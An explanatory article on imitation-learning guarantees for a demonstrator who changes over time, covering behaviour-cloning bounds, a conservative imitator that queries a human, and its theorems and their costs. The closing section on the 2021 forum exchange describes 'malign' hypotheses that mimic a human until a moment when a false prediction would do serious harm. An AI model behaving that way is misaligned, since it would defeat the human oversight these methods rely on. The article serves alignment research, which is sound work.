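# Imitation guarantees when the human demonstrator changes or reacts to the AI

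## What does an imitation guarantee assume about the person being imitated?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act from records of someone who already does the task. Engineers have applied it to self-driving cars, robot arms and video games. Training a language model to predict the next word of human text is a special case. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the aim as approximating the policy of an "expert". Under their definition, the expert can be one agent or several, but a single policy represents them all.

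Theorists have proved that some imitation learning systems will behave much as the demonstrator would. They model the demonstrator as a policy, so the proofs apply to the actual person only if she behaves like that policy throughout data collection.

Suppose a clerk decides applications to a town's hardship fund. She starts every morning with the same sum of money, and twenty applications reach her one at a time over the day. She approves each one, refuses it or asks for more papers. The town trains a program on her old files so that it can take over the work. The clerk is the *demonstrator* (most papers write "expert") and the program is the *imitator*. The *state* at each decision is the application in front of her and the money left. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *history* is the recorded sequence of past actions and observations,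 with a note of who chose each action, which so far has always been the clerk.

### The log-loss cloning bound

The simplest way to build the program is behaviour cloning: treat each past decision as a labelled example and fit a policy that predicts it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed the version that uses the logarithmic loss. The program starts from a finite list of candidate policies, Π. For each candidate it adds up log(1/p) over all the recorded decisions, where p is the probability the candidate gave to what the clerk actually did, and it keeps the candidate with the smallest total. The theorem needs *realizability*, the assumption that the clerk's true policy π* is somewhere on the list. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

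$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi},\, P^{\pi^*}\right) \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

- $\hat\pi$ is the policy the program ends up with.
- $P^{\pi}$ is the probability distribution over whole days of work when π makes the decisions. One day's complete record, from the first file to the last, is a *trajectory*.
- $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance. For every possible day, take the square root of its probability under each policy, subtract, square the difference, and add up the results. The total is 0 if the two policies produce identical distributions and 2 if no day is possible under both.
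- |Π| is the number of candidates, n the number of recorded days, and δ the allowed chance of an unlucky sample for which the inequality fails. The logarithm is natural.

With a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 recorded days, the right-hand side is 2 × log(100,000,000) / 1,000, or 2 × 18.42 / 1,000, which is about 0.037. (Some papers put a factor of one half into the definition of the distance. On that scale, which stops at 1, the same clerk comes out at 0.018.)

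The square root of that number, 0.19, is easier to interpret. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, note that if whole trajectories are scored for quality between 0 and 1, replacing the demonstrator with the imitator lowers the average score by at most this amount. For rare mishaps, the definition of the distance gives a tighter bound. If the clerk runs out of money before the last file on 2 days in 100, the program does so on at most (√0.02 + 0.19)² of days, or about 11 in 100. The bound still allows many bad days, even though 1,000 days is already about four years of work. Reducing the 0.19 to 0.05 would take nearly 15,000 days, or close to sixty years.

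The clerk doesn't have to be good at her job, because π* can be any policy. The theorem doesn't remove her slips either. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied a demonstrator who usually follows a clean policy but, with probability η at each step, draws an action from a noise distribution instead. Cloning the demonstrator's records produces an imitator close to the noisy demonstrator. To compete with the clean one from records alone, the learner needs a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with their length once η exceeds roughly one over that length, which for the clerk is about one slip a day.

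Realizability, the assumption that the list contains the demonstrator's policy, is equally doubtful. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) split an imitator's shortfall into optimisation error, finite-sample error and misspecification error. Misspecification error arises when realizability fails, and neither a better algorithm nor more computation reduces it. Log-loss cloning can also amplify it. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best candidate is at squared distance ε² from the demonstrator, but the cloned policy is at a distance of order ε² times the number of steps, until the distance reaches a constant level. With twenty files a day, a small flaw in the list could grow about twentyfold, constants aside. And if the clerk even once does something to which every candidate gives probability zero, every candidate's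 loss is infinite and the method cannot choose among them.

### Where her constancy enters the proof

Foster and colleagues prove the bound by treating cloning as maximum likelihood estimation, so the candidate with the smallest loss is the one under which the recorded days were most probable. The probabilities of the applications are the same for every candidate, so they cancel when candidates are compared. A shortened version of the proof shows what it requires of the clerk.

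Each day she works has one probability under her policy, π*, and another under a rival policy π at squared distance D² from hers. The square root of the ratio of the second to the first has expected value exactly 1 − D²/2. If she works n independent days under the same policy, the expected product of these square roots is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nD²/2). The program can choose π over π* only if the product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality the chance of this is no greater than the expected product. Setting the bound exp(−nD²/2) to δ/|Π| keeps the total chance over all rivals at or below δ, and solving for D² gives 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

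The n in the denominator is therefore the number of identical factors. If the clerk switches to another policy on day 600, the factor for that day becomes a different number, possibly above 1, and the π* in the formula no longer has a definite meaning. Dependence between days is a separate problem, because the expectation of a product generally equals the product of the expectations only when the draws are independent. The argument also assumes that the clerk's surroundings stay the same. If a recession changes who applies, the distribution over days changes even though she decides every file as before.

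Foster and colleagues state the underlying lemma for independent and identically distributed samples, a standard assumption. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, describe an older reduction that treats the decisions at a given step, collected across trajectories, as independent draws from one distribution. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines its dataset as independent trajectories from one unknown expert policy.

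The clerk has much more freedom within a day. Foster and colleagues define a policy as a sequence of functions, one for each time step, so she may be generous with the first file and strict with the twentieth, as long as she follows the same pattern every day. If the state includes the day's record so far, she may also respond to what happened that morning. In language modelling the state always includes such a record, because it is the entire text up to the current word.

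Treating her four years of work as one long episode, inside which she can learn as much as she likes, makes the bound useless. The formula allows it, but n is then 1, and even if the list of candidates stays at a million, the bound is 36.8 on a quantity that cannot exceed 2.

### Three meanings of "the demonstrator does not change"

Authors who say that the demonstrator is fixed may have any of three things in mind.

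The strictest assumption is that the person follows a *stationary policy*, which gives the same action probabilities whenever the current state is the same, regardless of the date or time. A clerk with a stationary policy cannot become stricter towards evening or better at the job over the months. A bad experience in the morning also cannot affect how she treats applicants in the afternoon, unless the state includes that experience.

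A *policy indexed by time step* has a separate rule for each step in the episode. It can represent a clerk who tires by the fifteenth file every day, because the tiredness always comes at the same step. It can't represent changes from one day to the next, such as learning, boredom with the job or a new view of what the fund is for. It also can't represent tiredness that depends on how hard the day has been, unless the state includes that information.

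Allowing the clerk a different rule at each position makes the bound larger. Suppose applications come in ten kinds, the state is just the kind, and the list contains every deterministic policy. With three actions, a stationary clerk has 3¹⁰ possible policies, and the bound for 1,000 days at δ = 0.01 is 0.031. With an unrelated rule for each of the twenty positions, the list grows to 3²⁰⁰ policies and the bound to 0.45. The square root of 0.45 is 0.67, so a score between 0 and 1 could drop by as much as 0.67. Foster and colleagues note that, in general, the bound is independent of the episode's length only when the rules for different steps share their parameters.

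The loosest meaning is a *fixed history-dependent policy*. The action probabilities may depend on everything recorded since the first day, as long as the function from record to probabilities never changes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines policies this way and notes that they may "qualitatively change over time". A clerk who becomes more careful after each approval that turns out badly fits the definition. So does a clerk who switches to a stricter rule on a set day in her third year, because the length of the history gives the date. Cloning whole days cannot accommodate either clerk. Cohen and colleagues prove their results for a different learner, a Bayesian imitator that hands some decisions back to the demonstrator.

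The definition doesn't allow the person's action probabilities to depend on facts outside the record. Two clerks with the same history up to this minute must have the same action probabilities now, even if one of them slept badly. The definition can treat bad sleep only as chance, by averaging over all the nights that are consistent with the record.

Every stationary policy is also a policy indexed by time step, and every policy indexed by time step is also history-dependent. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out this sort of nesting, following a standard textbook. But the term "non-stationary" does not consistently refer to one level of it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) applies the term to policies that depend on the time step or the phase of a movement, as when a robot arm has to reproduce the speed of a gesture. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods,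 Environments and Metrics* (2024) uses it for a policy that maps a sequence of states to actions, and so depends on history. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) uses it for a person whose policy differs from one demonstration to the next. A theorem for "non-stationary experts" may therefore apply to a clerk who tires every afternoon but not to one who is still learning the job.

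### Drift, hidden state and reaction

Suppose the clerk's refusal rate rises in March. We may not be able to tell why from the files alone, and the effect on a proof depends on the reason.

She may have learned how often applicants conceal income, and would have become stricter whether or not anyone was building a program. This is *drift*, a change in the demonstrator's behaviour that would happen with or without the imitator. In Giles and Chan's simple model, the person has parameters, one function turns them into a policy, and another updates them at the end of each trajectory. The policy therefore stays fixed during a demonstration but changes between demonstrations, and the cloning bound assumes this does not happen. Drift makes a proof harder because early and late records describe different policies, so the estimate has no single target to approach.

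She may instead have been sleeping badly. Her way of deciding hasn't changed, but one of its inputs, her fatigue, is missing from the record. Such an unrecorded input is called *hidden state*. The definitions above imply that its effect on the cloning bound depends on how long the hidden condition lasts and what else it affects.

If her mood is drawn anew each morning and affects only her own decisions, the days are still independent draws from one distribution, a blend of her good and bad days. The bound can then hold for the blend. But the blended policy depends on the day's record, because three refusals in a row suggest a bad day and make a fourth more likely. Realizability therefore fails if the candidate policies look only at the current application, since none of them matches the blend. If the mood lasts for weeks, the days are no longer independent.

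The hardest case is a hidden fact that affects both her choices and the events around her. Suppose she hears that a batch of applications contains forged payslips and refuses most of that batch. The program has only the files, in which refusals cluster. Running alone, it may refuse three honest applicants by chance, treat its own refusals as a sign of forgery, and refuse the rest. Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use the term "delusions" for such errors, in which a system treats its own actions as evidence about the task. The standard example in driving is a car that learns to brake when its brake light is already on, because the two went together in the human's data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) traces both the braking and the light to a hazard that the driver saw and the learner did not. *Causal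 Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022) shows that such errors can arise even when the demonstrator knows nothing special. A disturbance that persists from one action to the next is enough, because it affects the next state through the first action and then also affects the action taken in that state. Hidden state therefore differs from drift in that, even if the person's rule never changes, there may be no policy based only on the record that reproduces what she does.

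The clerk may instead be stricter because of the program. Perhaps it now handles the easy files and passes her the doubtful ones, and a day of doubtful files has made her wary. Perhaps she thinks it approves too freely and is compensating. This is *reaction*, which is change caused by the imitator's presence, actions or outputs. It can't affect files she completed before the program existed, but it becomes possible once the two share the work. The usual models of interactive learning leave it out. In Foster and colleagues' version, the learner runs its own policy and asks the expert what she would do in each state it reaches, and her answer comes from the same policy π* no matter whose actions led to that state.

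Cohen and colleagues' setting allows the demonstrator to react to the AI, because the history records who chose each action. For example, a clerk who checks less carefully after the program has made ten decisions in a row has a policy that depends on that record. Such reactions make a proof harder because the program's actions help determine the policy it is meant to imitate. The decisions the clerk makes alongside the program and those she would have made alone are different standards, and a theorem has to specify which one its bound applies to.

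## Can an imitator be proved faithful to someone whose behaviour keeps changing?

The cloning bound gives no useful guarantee for a clerk who changes from month to month, because her four years of work then count as a single example. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for this situation, where the history never restarts and both the clerk and the town around her may change for as long as the imitator runs.

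Earlier formal work on imitation, by their account, always assumed episodes that restart. A driving program fits that assumption if it gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car. Without restarts, training and use are also no longer separate. The imitator starts work with no information about the clerk, and at first it hands many files back to her. A *query* is a step at which she chooses the action and the imitator learns from it. Queries become rarer over time but may never stop, so the clerk has to remain available.

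### From weights to a decision

The programmers begin with a list Π of demonstrator models, each a policy that may depend on the whole history. The list can be infinite but must be countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered one after another. Each model π has a *prior weight* w(π) above zero, which is the probability, before any data, that the clerk follows π. The weights add up to 1. For example, Cohen and colleagues suggest listing every computer program that computes a policy in linear time and giving shorter programs more weight.

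At each step the imitator first works out how plausible each model is after the history so far:

$$w(\pi \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k<t:\;q_k=1}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k}).$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step t, $a_k$ is the action at step k, and $q_k = 1$ means that the clerk chose it. The product omits steps where the imitator chose, because those actions are not evidence about the clerk. Counting them would repeat the "delusion" of a system that learns from its own behaviour. They stay in the history, so a model can still predict how she responds to them.

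Next the imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps a *top set*. The nth model is included if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of the first n, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the programmers choose. Suppose five models have weights 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and α is 0.1. The third model qualifies because 0.15/0.95 is about 0.16, but the fourth fails because 0.04/0.99 is about 0.04. The top set holds at most 1/α models, because the nth model has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n.

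For each action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. For one application the three models might predict the following:

| | Approve | Refuse | Ask for papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The minima add up to 0.7. The imitator approves with probability 0.5, refuses with probability 0.1, asks for more papers with probability 0.1, and passes the file to the clerk with the remaining probability of 0.3, which is the query probability, θ. If α were 0.04, the fourth model would join the top set. If that model predicted 0 for approval, 0.8 for refusal and 0.2 for more papers, the minima would fall to 0, 0.1 and 0.1. The imitator would then never approve this application on its own, and θ would rise to 0.8.

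A standard Bayesian learner would average the models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that an average leaves some probability on actions the demonstrator would never take, because the learner doesn't yet have enough data to exclude them. With the minimum, an action is excluded if even one model gives it zero probability. The idea came from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes a reward-seeking agent designed to keep risky events unlikely. For the imitator, taking the minimum means that, as long as the clerk's true policy is in the top set, it never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than she would.

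### What the theorems promise

All the results assume realizability, which here means that the clerk's policy $\pi^d$ is on the list. Theorem 1 limits the querying. With $|\mathcal A|$ for the number of actions and $\theta_t$ for the query probability at step t,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\right] \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\right).$$

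The sum is finite even over an endless future, so the query probability has to shrink towards zero, but the number of queries need not be finite. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, its cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the clerk could expect about 2,000 queries in the first million steps, and that total would keep growing without limit. Under the proof's bound, the expected number of queries grows at most like the two-thirds power of the number of steps, so the share of files she sees still falls to zero.

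Theorem 2 concerns the top set:

$$P\left(\pi^d \text{ is in the top set at every step}\right) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)}.$$

If her policy has a prior weight of 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, it stays in the top set for ever with probability at least 0.99. If α is larger than the prior weight, the theorem gives no guarantee. A commenter on the announcement, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, gave an example in which ten billion models have equal weights and have all predicted equally well so far, and α is 1/10,000. The top set then holds only 10,000 models, chosen arbitrarily, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being included.

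Theorem 3 is the reason for calling the system an imitator. Write E for the event in Theorem 2, and $\pi^i(a\mid h_{<t})$ for the probability that the imitator takes action a without asking. If α is below $w(\pi^d)$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\sum_{a}\big|\pi^i(a\mid h_{<t})-\pi^d(a\mid h_{<t})\big|\Big)^{3}\,\Big|\;E\right] \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(24/w(\pi^d)+12\right)}{1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)}.$$

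The inner sum is the gap between imitator and clerk at one step. Because the cubes of the gaps have a finite total, the expected number of steps with a gap above any fixed size, say 0.1, is finite. None of the three theorems is of much use alone. An imitator that always asks would make no errors, and one that rarely keeps the truth in its top set would satisfy Theorem 3 only in rare cases.

Theorem 3 measures the gap on the histories that the imitator itself produces. If the imitator wrongly refuses a hundred applicants in its first month, the theorem takes those refusals as given and compares what it does next with what the clerk would do. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object to this kind of comparison in general, because a learner can pass it after a disaster that the person would have avoided. Cohen and colleagues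 prove two further theorems about the whole course of events, but these require an extra condition, called fairness, on how the clerk and the environment respond to the imitator.

The numbers in Theorems 1 and 3 are enormous. With three actions and the values above for α and the prior weight, the right-hand side of Theorem 1 is about 7 × 10¹⁹. Each query probability is at most 1, so the bound rules nothing out until the imitator has handled that many files, which would take about 14 quadrillion years at 5,000 files a year. The theorem therefore proves that the query probability falls towards zero but gives no useful estimate of when.

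Part of the problem may lie in the proof. Since α has to be below the prior weight w, the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible. Some dependence on 1/w is unavoidable. Suppose the list has N equally weighted models, and each wrong one disagrees with the clerk at only one step, which is different for each model. Every such step needs a query, and each query eliminates only one model. A commenter raised a version of this example and suspected that the prior weight of a realistic demonstrator model would be far too small for such a rate to be acceptable. One of the authors agreed about the example but called it preposterous as a description of the real world, where a single observation would usually eliminate at least half of the leading wrong models. The commenter replied, correctly it seems, that the practical case then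 rests more on this expectation than on the theorem, and that someone should formalise it. The paper offers only an informal version, in which the clerk makes the first few thousand decisions alone and the weights at the end of that period are treated as the new prior.

### Why the proof tolerates change

Theorem 2 has a short proof, and it shows best what the argument needs from the clerk. Let z be 1 divided by the current weight of her true policy. When the imitator acts alone, no weights change and z stays where it is. When it asks, she takes action a with probability $\pi^d(a\mid h)$, and Bayes' rule multiplies z by $m(a)/\pi^d(a\mid h)$, where m(a) is the weighted average of all the models' probabilities for a. The expected value of this factor is

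$$\sum_{a}\pi^d(a\mid h)\,\frac{m(a)}{\pi^d(a\mid h)} \;=\; \sum_a m(a)\;\le\;1,$$

with the sums taken over the actions she might take. So z never rises in expectation.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare z to the price of a share on which nobody can expect to make money. The price starts at $1/w(\pi^d)$. If the chance of it ever reaching 1/α were greater than $\alpha/w(\pi^d)$, an investor could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at 1/α, which contradicts what we have just shown. As long as z stays below 1/α, the true policy's weight is above α. The policy is then in the top set, because the combined weight it is measured against is never more than 1.

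The clerk's probability $\pi^d(a\mid h)$ cancels separately at every step. This requires her action to be drawn from the probabilities her policy gives for the history at that moment, but those probabilities can differ from last year's. The factors in this proof can therefore all be different, whereas the cloning proof multiplied n identical factors, one for each day, and failed when one of them changed.

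Theorem 1 is harder to prove because the weights must also settle. The proof starts with a learner that sees every action. It takes a weighted average of the predictions of the n models with the most weight. Over an infinite sequence, the squared errors of this average have an expected total of at most 6/w + 3. The same bound holds for the average of the top n − 1 models, which differs only by leaving out the nth model. If the nth model has at least a share α of the weight, its predictions can't stay far from the truth while both averages approach the truth. The predictions of every model in the top set must therefore converge to the truth. Dividing by the share multiplies the bound by 1/α², and summing the errors of up to 1/α models multiplies it by another 1/α.

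Once the top models agree, the lowest probabilities they assign to each choice add up to nearly 1, and the squares of the learner's leftover probabilities have a finite sum. But the imitator sees the clerk's choice only when it asks, which it does with the leftover probability, θ. The proof therefore bounds the sum of θ × θ², which is why the result involves a cube.

Theorem 3 then follows. If the true policy is in the top set, no minimum is above the clerk's own probability, so the differences all have the same sign and add up to the leftover probability θ. The imitator's distance from the clerk therefore equals its query probability, which it can calculate.

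### A travel agency with three clients

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a small simulated problem. An employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, she sends a colleague four yes-or-no answers about whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a setting that looks good in photographs. She answers partly at random, because the clients like variety. For each client and each feature, the chance of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are twelve of these unknown chances, each with three possible values, so the list contains 3¹², or 531,441, models.

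At each step, the first client makes a request with probability 1/4, each of the other two does so with probability 1/16, and otherwise nobody does. A client quits if the recommendations so far make some other pattern of tastes more than a hundred times as likely as the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single no.

With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged 487 ± 53 queries in 32,768 steps across 20 random seeds, and no client quit in any run. Requests arrive on three of every eight steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of them.

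Step 1,000 of one run shows how cautious the imitator is with such a small α. For one combination of answers to the second client, the leading model gave a probability of 0.222. Another model in the top set gave 0.111, and the imitator used this lower figure even though that model had only about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight.

We can also compare the theorems with the simulation's results, which the paper doesn't do. If all the models start with equal weight, Theorem 2 implies that the chance of ever losing the true model is at most about 5 in a billion. Theorem 1 limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but over 32,768 steps that sum can't exceed 32,768, because each probability is at most 1. The imitator queried the demonstrator far less often than the theorem can guarantee.

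This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the algorithm on a person whose behaviour changes. Every model on the list depends only on who is asking now, so the employee follows a stationary policy.

### The rule of change must be on the list

The clerk's behaviour can change because her policy, though fixed, can be any function of the history. Suppose she approves a certain kind of application with probability 0.8 until ten of the people she approved turn out to have concealed income, and with probability 0.5 from then on. A single model can describe both periods by counting the bad cases in the history. Another commenter on the announcement correctly called the demonstrator's policy in this mathematics immutable, since $\pi^d$ already specifies how likely she is to take each action after every possible history.

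So the theorems assume that the rule by which she changes is on the list, with some prior weight. This is much weaker than assuming stationarity, meaning that she stays the same, and it explains how a proof about "totally general" demonstrators is possible. It is also much harder to check. The town could look for a change in her approval rate by comparing two years of files, but no set of files can confirm that the list contains the rule behind all her future changes. A more complicated rule is also likely to have a smaller prior weight, and every bound above depends on that weight.

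When the clerk's rule is on the list, the imitator can query at the right moments. Suppose the top set contains the clerk's true model and a rival that always puts the probability of approval at 0.8. The two agree until the tenth bad case, so the imitator has no need to ask before then. After that case, the true model might give probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for approving, refusing and asking for papers, while the rival still gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Adding the lower of the two probabilities for each action gives 0.7, so θ jumps from zero to 0.3. A co-author described such queries as infrequent but "well-timed".

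When the rule is missing, the cancellation in the proof of Theorem 2 fails because the clerk's actions no longer come from any model on the list. The top models may then agree with one another but all be out of date, so the query probability stays low while the imitator makes mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe a fallback for a list without the true model, in which the weight gathers on the models closest to the truth, but they state it for independent data from one fixed distribution, which a changing clerk doesn't produce.

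Plaut and colleagues' learner shows why the generality of the list matters. It too works without restarts and asks a mentor for help, and both its rate of asking and its average shortfall in reward go to zero. Unlike the conservative imitator, it has a guarantee that compares the results of its actions with what the mentor would have achieved from the same start. But it considers only stationary policies, each with one action per state, so a changing mentor fits only if the state includes the whole history. The learner also needs similar states to call for similar actions, and it is far from obvious when two four-year histories are similar.

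Cohen and colleagues write that the main weaknesses of their results are that they require "a model class that includes the truth and a good choice of α". They call the first requirement, realizability, infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will never match her exactly. They consider it plausible that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes a certain kind of disaster, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they do not prove this.

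They advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true policy. Nobody knows that weight, because the true policy is unknown, and they offer no general method for estimating it. An experiment by Bengio and colleagues suggests that the choice of α matters a great deal. They used the same kind of top set to block dangerous moves in a simulated gambling game, where a slot machine exploded if it paid out too much. Their safeguard used the highest risk of explosion that any top model predicted. Over 10,000 episodes, an α close to 1 blocked few moves and led to frequent explosions, while an α close to 0 blocked nearly everything, so the player survived but won little. An imitator with too small an α would similarly keep sending files back to the clerk.

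There is also no practical way yet to build the imitator for a realistic list. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues call this intractable and say that how to approximate it is an open question. They mention using an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, in place of the top set, but they hesitate to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible. In the forum discussion, a commenter warned that networks trained in the same way may share errors and then agree when they should disagree. An author accepted the point and replied that the solution applies to idealised Bayesian reasoning.

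## What does each change cost, and would the imitator notice a late one?

Every guarantee for the conservative imitator depends on w, the prior weight of the clerk's true policy, and a clerk who changes takes longer to describe than one who stays the same. The extra length is easiest to measure in bits. A model with prior weight w has a description length of log₂(1/w) bits, so a weight of 1/1,000 corresponds to about 10 bits, and each further bit halves the weight.

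### The price of a change

Suppose the clerk always follows one of m base policies, but switches from one to another k times in T steps. To describe her whole career, we have to name her first policy, the policy she adopts at each switch, and the steps at which she switches. If the prior treats all such careers alike, the price is about

$$(k+1)\log_2 m \;+\; \log_2\binom{T}{k}\ \text{bits},$$

where the last term counts the ways of choosing k steps out of T. With 1,000 base policies, 10,000 steps (two years of files) and five switches, the policies cost 59.8 bits and the dates 59.5. The total of about 119 bits corresponds to a weight near 10⁻³⁶, compared with 10⁻³ for a clerk who never switches.

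This way of counting comes from the theory of prediction with expert advice, in which an "expert" is any forecasting rule and has nothing to do with the demonstrator. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, gave an algorithm that does nearly as well as the best sequence of n experts with k switches, chosen in hindsight. Over ℓ steps, its extra loss is of order k log n + k log(ℓ/k), which has the same two parts as the price above. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, relate such losses to the number of bits needed to encode the sequence. They also show that returning to an earlier expert is cheaper than finding a new one. If our clerk only alternates between two of the thousand policies, the same five switches cost about 84 bits. (Their own algorithm pays for the dates twice, which would cancel the saving here.)

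The prior also has to allow for uncertainty about how often she switches. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) compares several priors over sequences of experts, and mentions experts who learn from their mistakes or have occasional bad days. The simplest prior gives a switch the same probability at every step. With the correct probability, one in 2,000, encoding the dates of our five switches takes about 62 bits. If the programmers guess one in 100, it takes 178. Learning the rate from the data avoids most of that increase. It adds at most 1 + ½ log₂ T bits to the 62 over T steps, or 7.6 bits over 10,000 steps.

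Koolen and de Rooij also analyse a prior under which switches become less likely over time. The extra loss from switching then depends on when the last switch happens, not on how long the sequence continues afterwards. If the clerk makes her fifth and last switch at step 500, her switches add at most 120 bits of loss, even if she then works for another million steps.

The pattern of change therefore matters more than the amount. The following figures for each change come from the formula above, except the one for the learning curve. That curve is a rule with three numbers (where her approval rate starts, where it ends and how fast it moves), each taken from 100 possible values.

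| How the clerk changes | Bits over 10,000 steps | Bits over 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 10 |
| Along a learning curve | 20 | 20 |
| Five switches on arbitrary dates | 119 | 136 |
| One switch per 2,000 steps on average | 119 | 1,125 |

A clerk who learns steadily changes at every step, but this weakens the guarantee only a little because one short rule covers all the changes. Arbitrary switches at a constant rate weaken it by an amount that grows in proportion to T. If those switches never stop, she generally can't be on the imitator's list, because a countable list can't hold every infinite sequence of switches. Similarly, in the theory of expert advice, no forecaster can match a sequence of experts that may switch at every step, as György, Linder and Lugosi (2012) point out in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*.

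The programmers can avoid the growing penalty by adding one model in which the demonstrator switches policies at random, at a known rate. Its action probabilities are an average over the policies she might be following now. If she does switch at random, this average is a fixed history-dependent policy, and its weight doesn't shrink with T. But the theorems then guarantee only that the imitator resembles the average. After a long period without queries, the average spreads over all thousand policies, whichever one she is actually using.

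### What the price does to the bounds

Five switches add little to the loss of a Bayesian predictor that averages all its models and sees every action. With N equally weighted models, the predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the best model by at most ln N, however long the sequence, as Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note. With unequal weights, the excess is at most the negative logarithm of the best model's prior weight. Five switches raise this bound from 10 bits to 119, or about a hundredth of a bit for each of the 10,000 decisions.

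Changes in the demonstrator increase the bound much more for the querying imitator. The bound in Theorem 1 grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w, so each extra bit multiplies it by 16. One switch in 10,000 steps adds 23 bits and multiplies the bound by about 10²⁸. With five switches and three possible actions, the bound exceeds 10¹⁴⁵.

Theorem 1 is informative about the first T steps only if its right-hand side is smaller than T, which is hard to achieve even without any change. If the programmers are almost certain of the clerk's policy in advance, so that w is close to 1, and they set α to 0.01, the right-hand side is still about 108 million. At 5,000 files a year, the clerk would need more than 20,000 years to work through that many.

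Cohen and colleagues compare their bound with two standard cases. The errors of full Bayesian prediction grow with log(1/w), while the errors of a predictor that uses only its most probable model can grow with 1/w. They place their imitator closer to the second case, but their travel agency simulation looks more like the first. The true model there took 19 bits to specify, and the imitator made roughly 26 queries for each bit. If that ratio held for a clerk with five switches, she would have to answer about 3,000 queries, which is a lot for two years but not absurd.

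There is little reason to expect it to hold. The half-million models in the simulation are combinations of twelve separate chances, so a single answer is evidence about a large share of them. But two models of the clerk that differ only in a switch next March give identical predictions until then, so no earlier query can distinguish them.

### The 2021 exchange about query counts

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post announcing the imitator, prompted a discussion about models that agree until one particular step. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the hard case mentioned earlier, in which every query eliminates only one wrong model. He added one decision, not known in advance, at which all the wrong models make the same catastrophic prediction. The learner therefore can't trust even a near-unanimous majority and has to ask every time, and the number of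 queries grows as 1/w. Christiano guessed that w for a real person is below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which makes −log₂ w more than a hundred trillion bits. Michael Cohen replied that the dependence on w was certainly no better than Christiano said, and that the bound Cohen himself had proved was worse.

Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher, then sketched a rule that needs fewer queries. She was concerned with *malign* hypotheses, which predict the human correctly until a moment when a false prediction would do serious harm. Her sketch assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, that the malign ones together weigh at most ε, and that a predictor with no malign hypotheses is safe. Every hypothesis predicts one of two actions with certainty, and the learner adds up the weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action. It takes an action if that action's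 total exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other, and otherwise it asks the human.

While the surviving weight is well above ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight. This takes about log(1/ε) queries. After that, the surviving weight is around ε and each hypothesis holds at least δ of it, so at most about ε/δ hypotheses remain. Each later query eliminates at least one. The total is of order

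$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If δ is one in a million and ε is one in a thousand, this comes to about 1,010 queries, compared with a million in Christiano's case.

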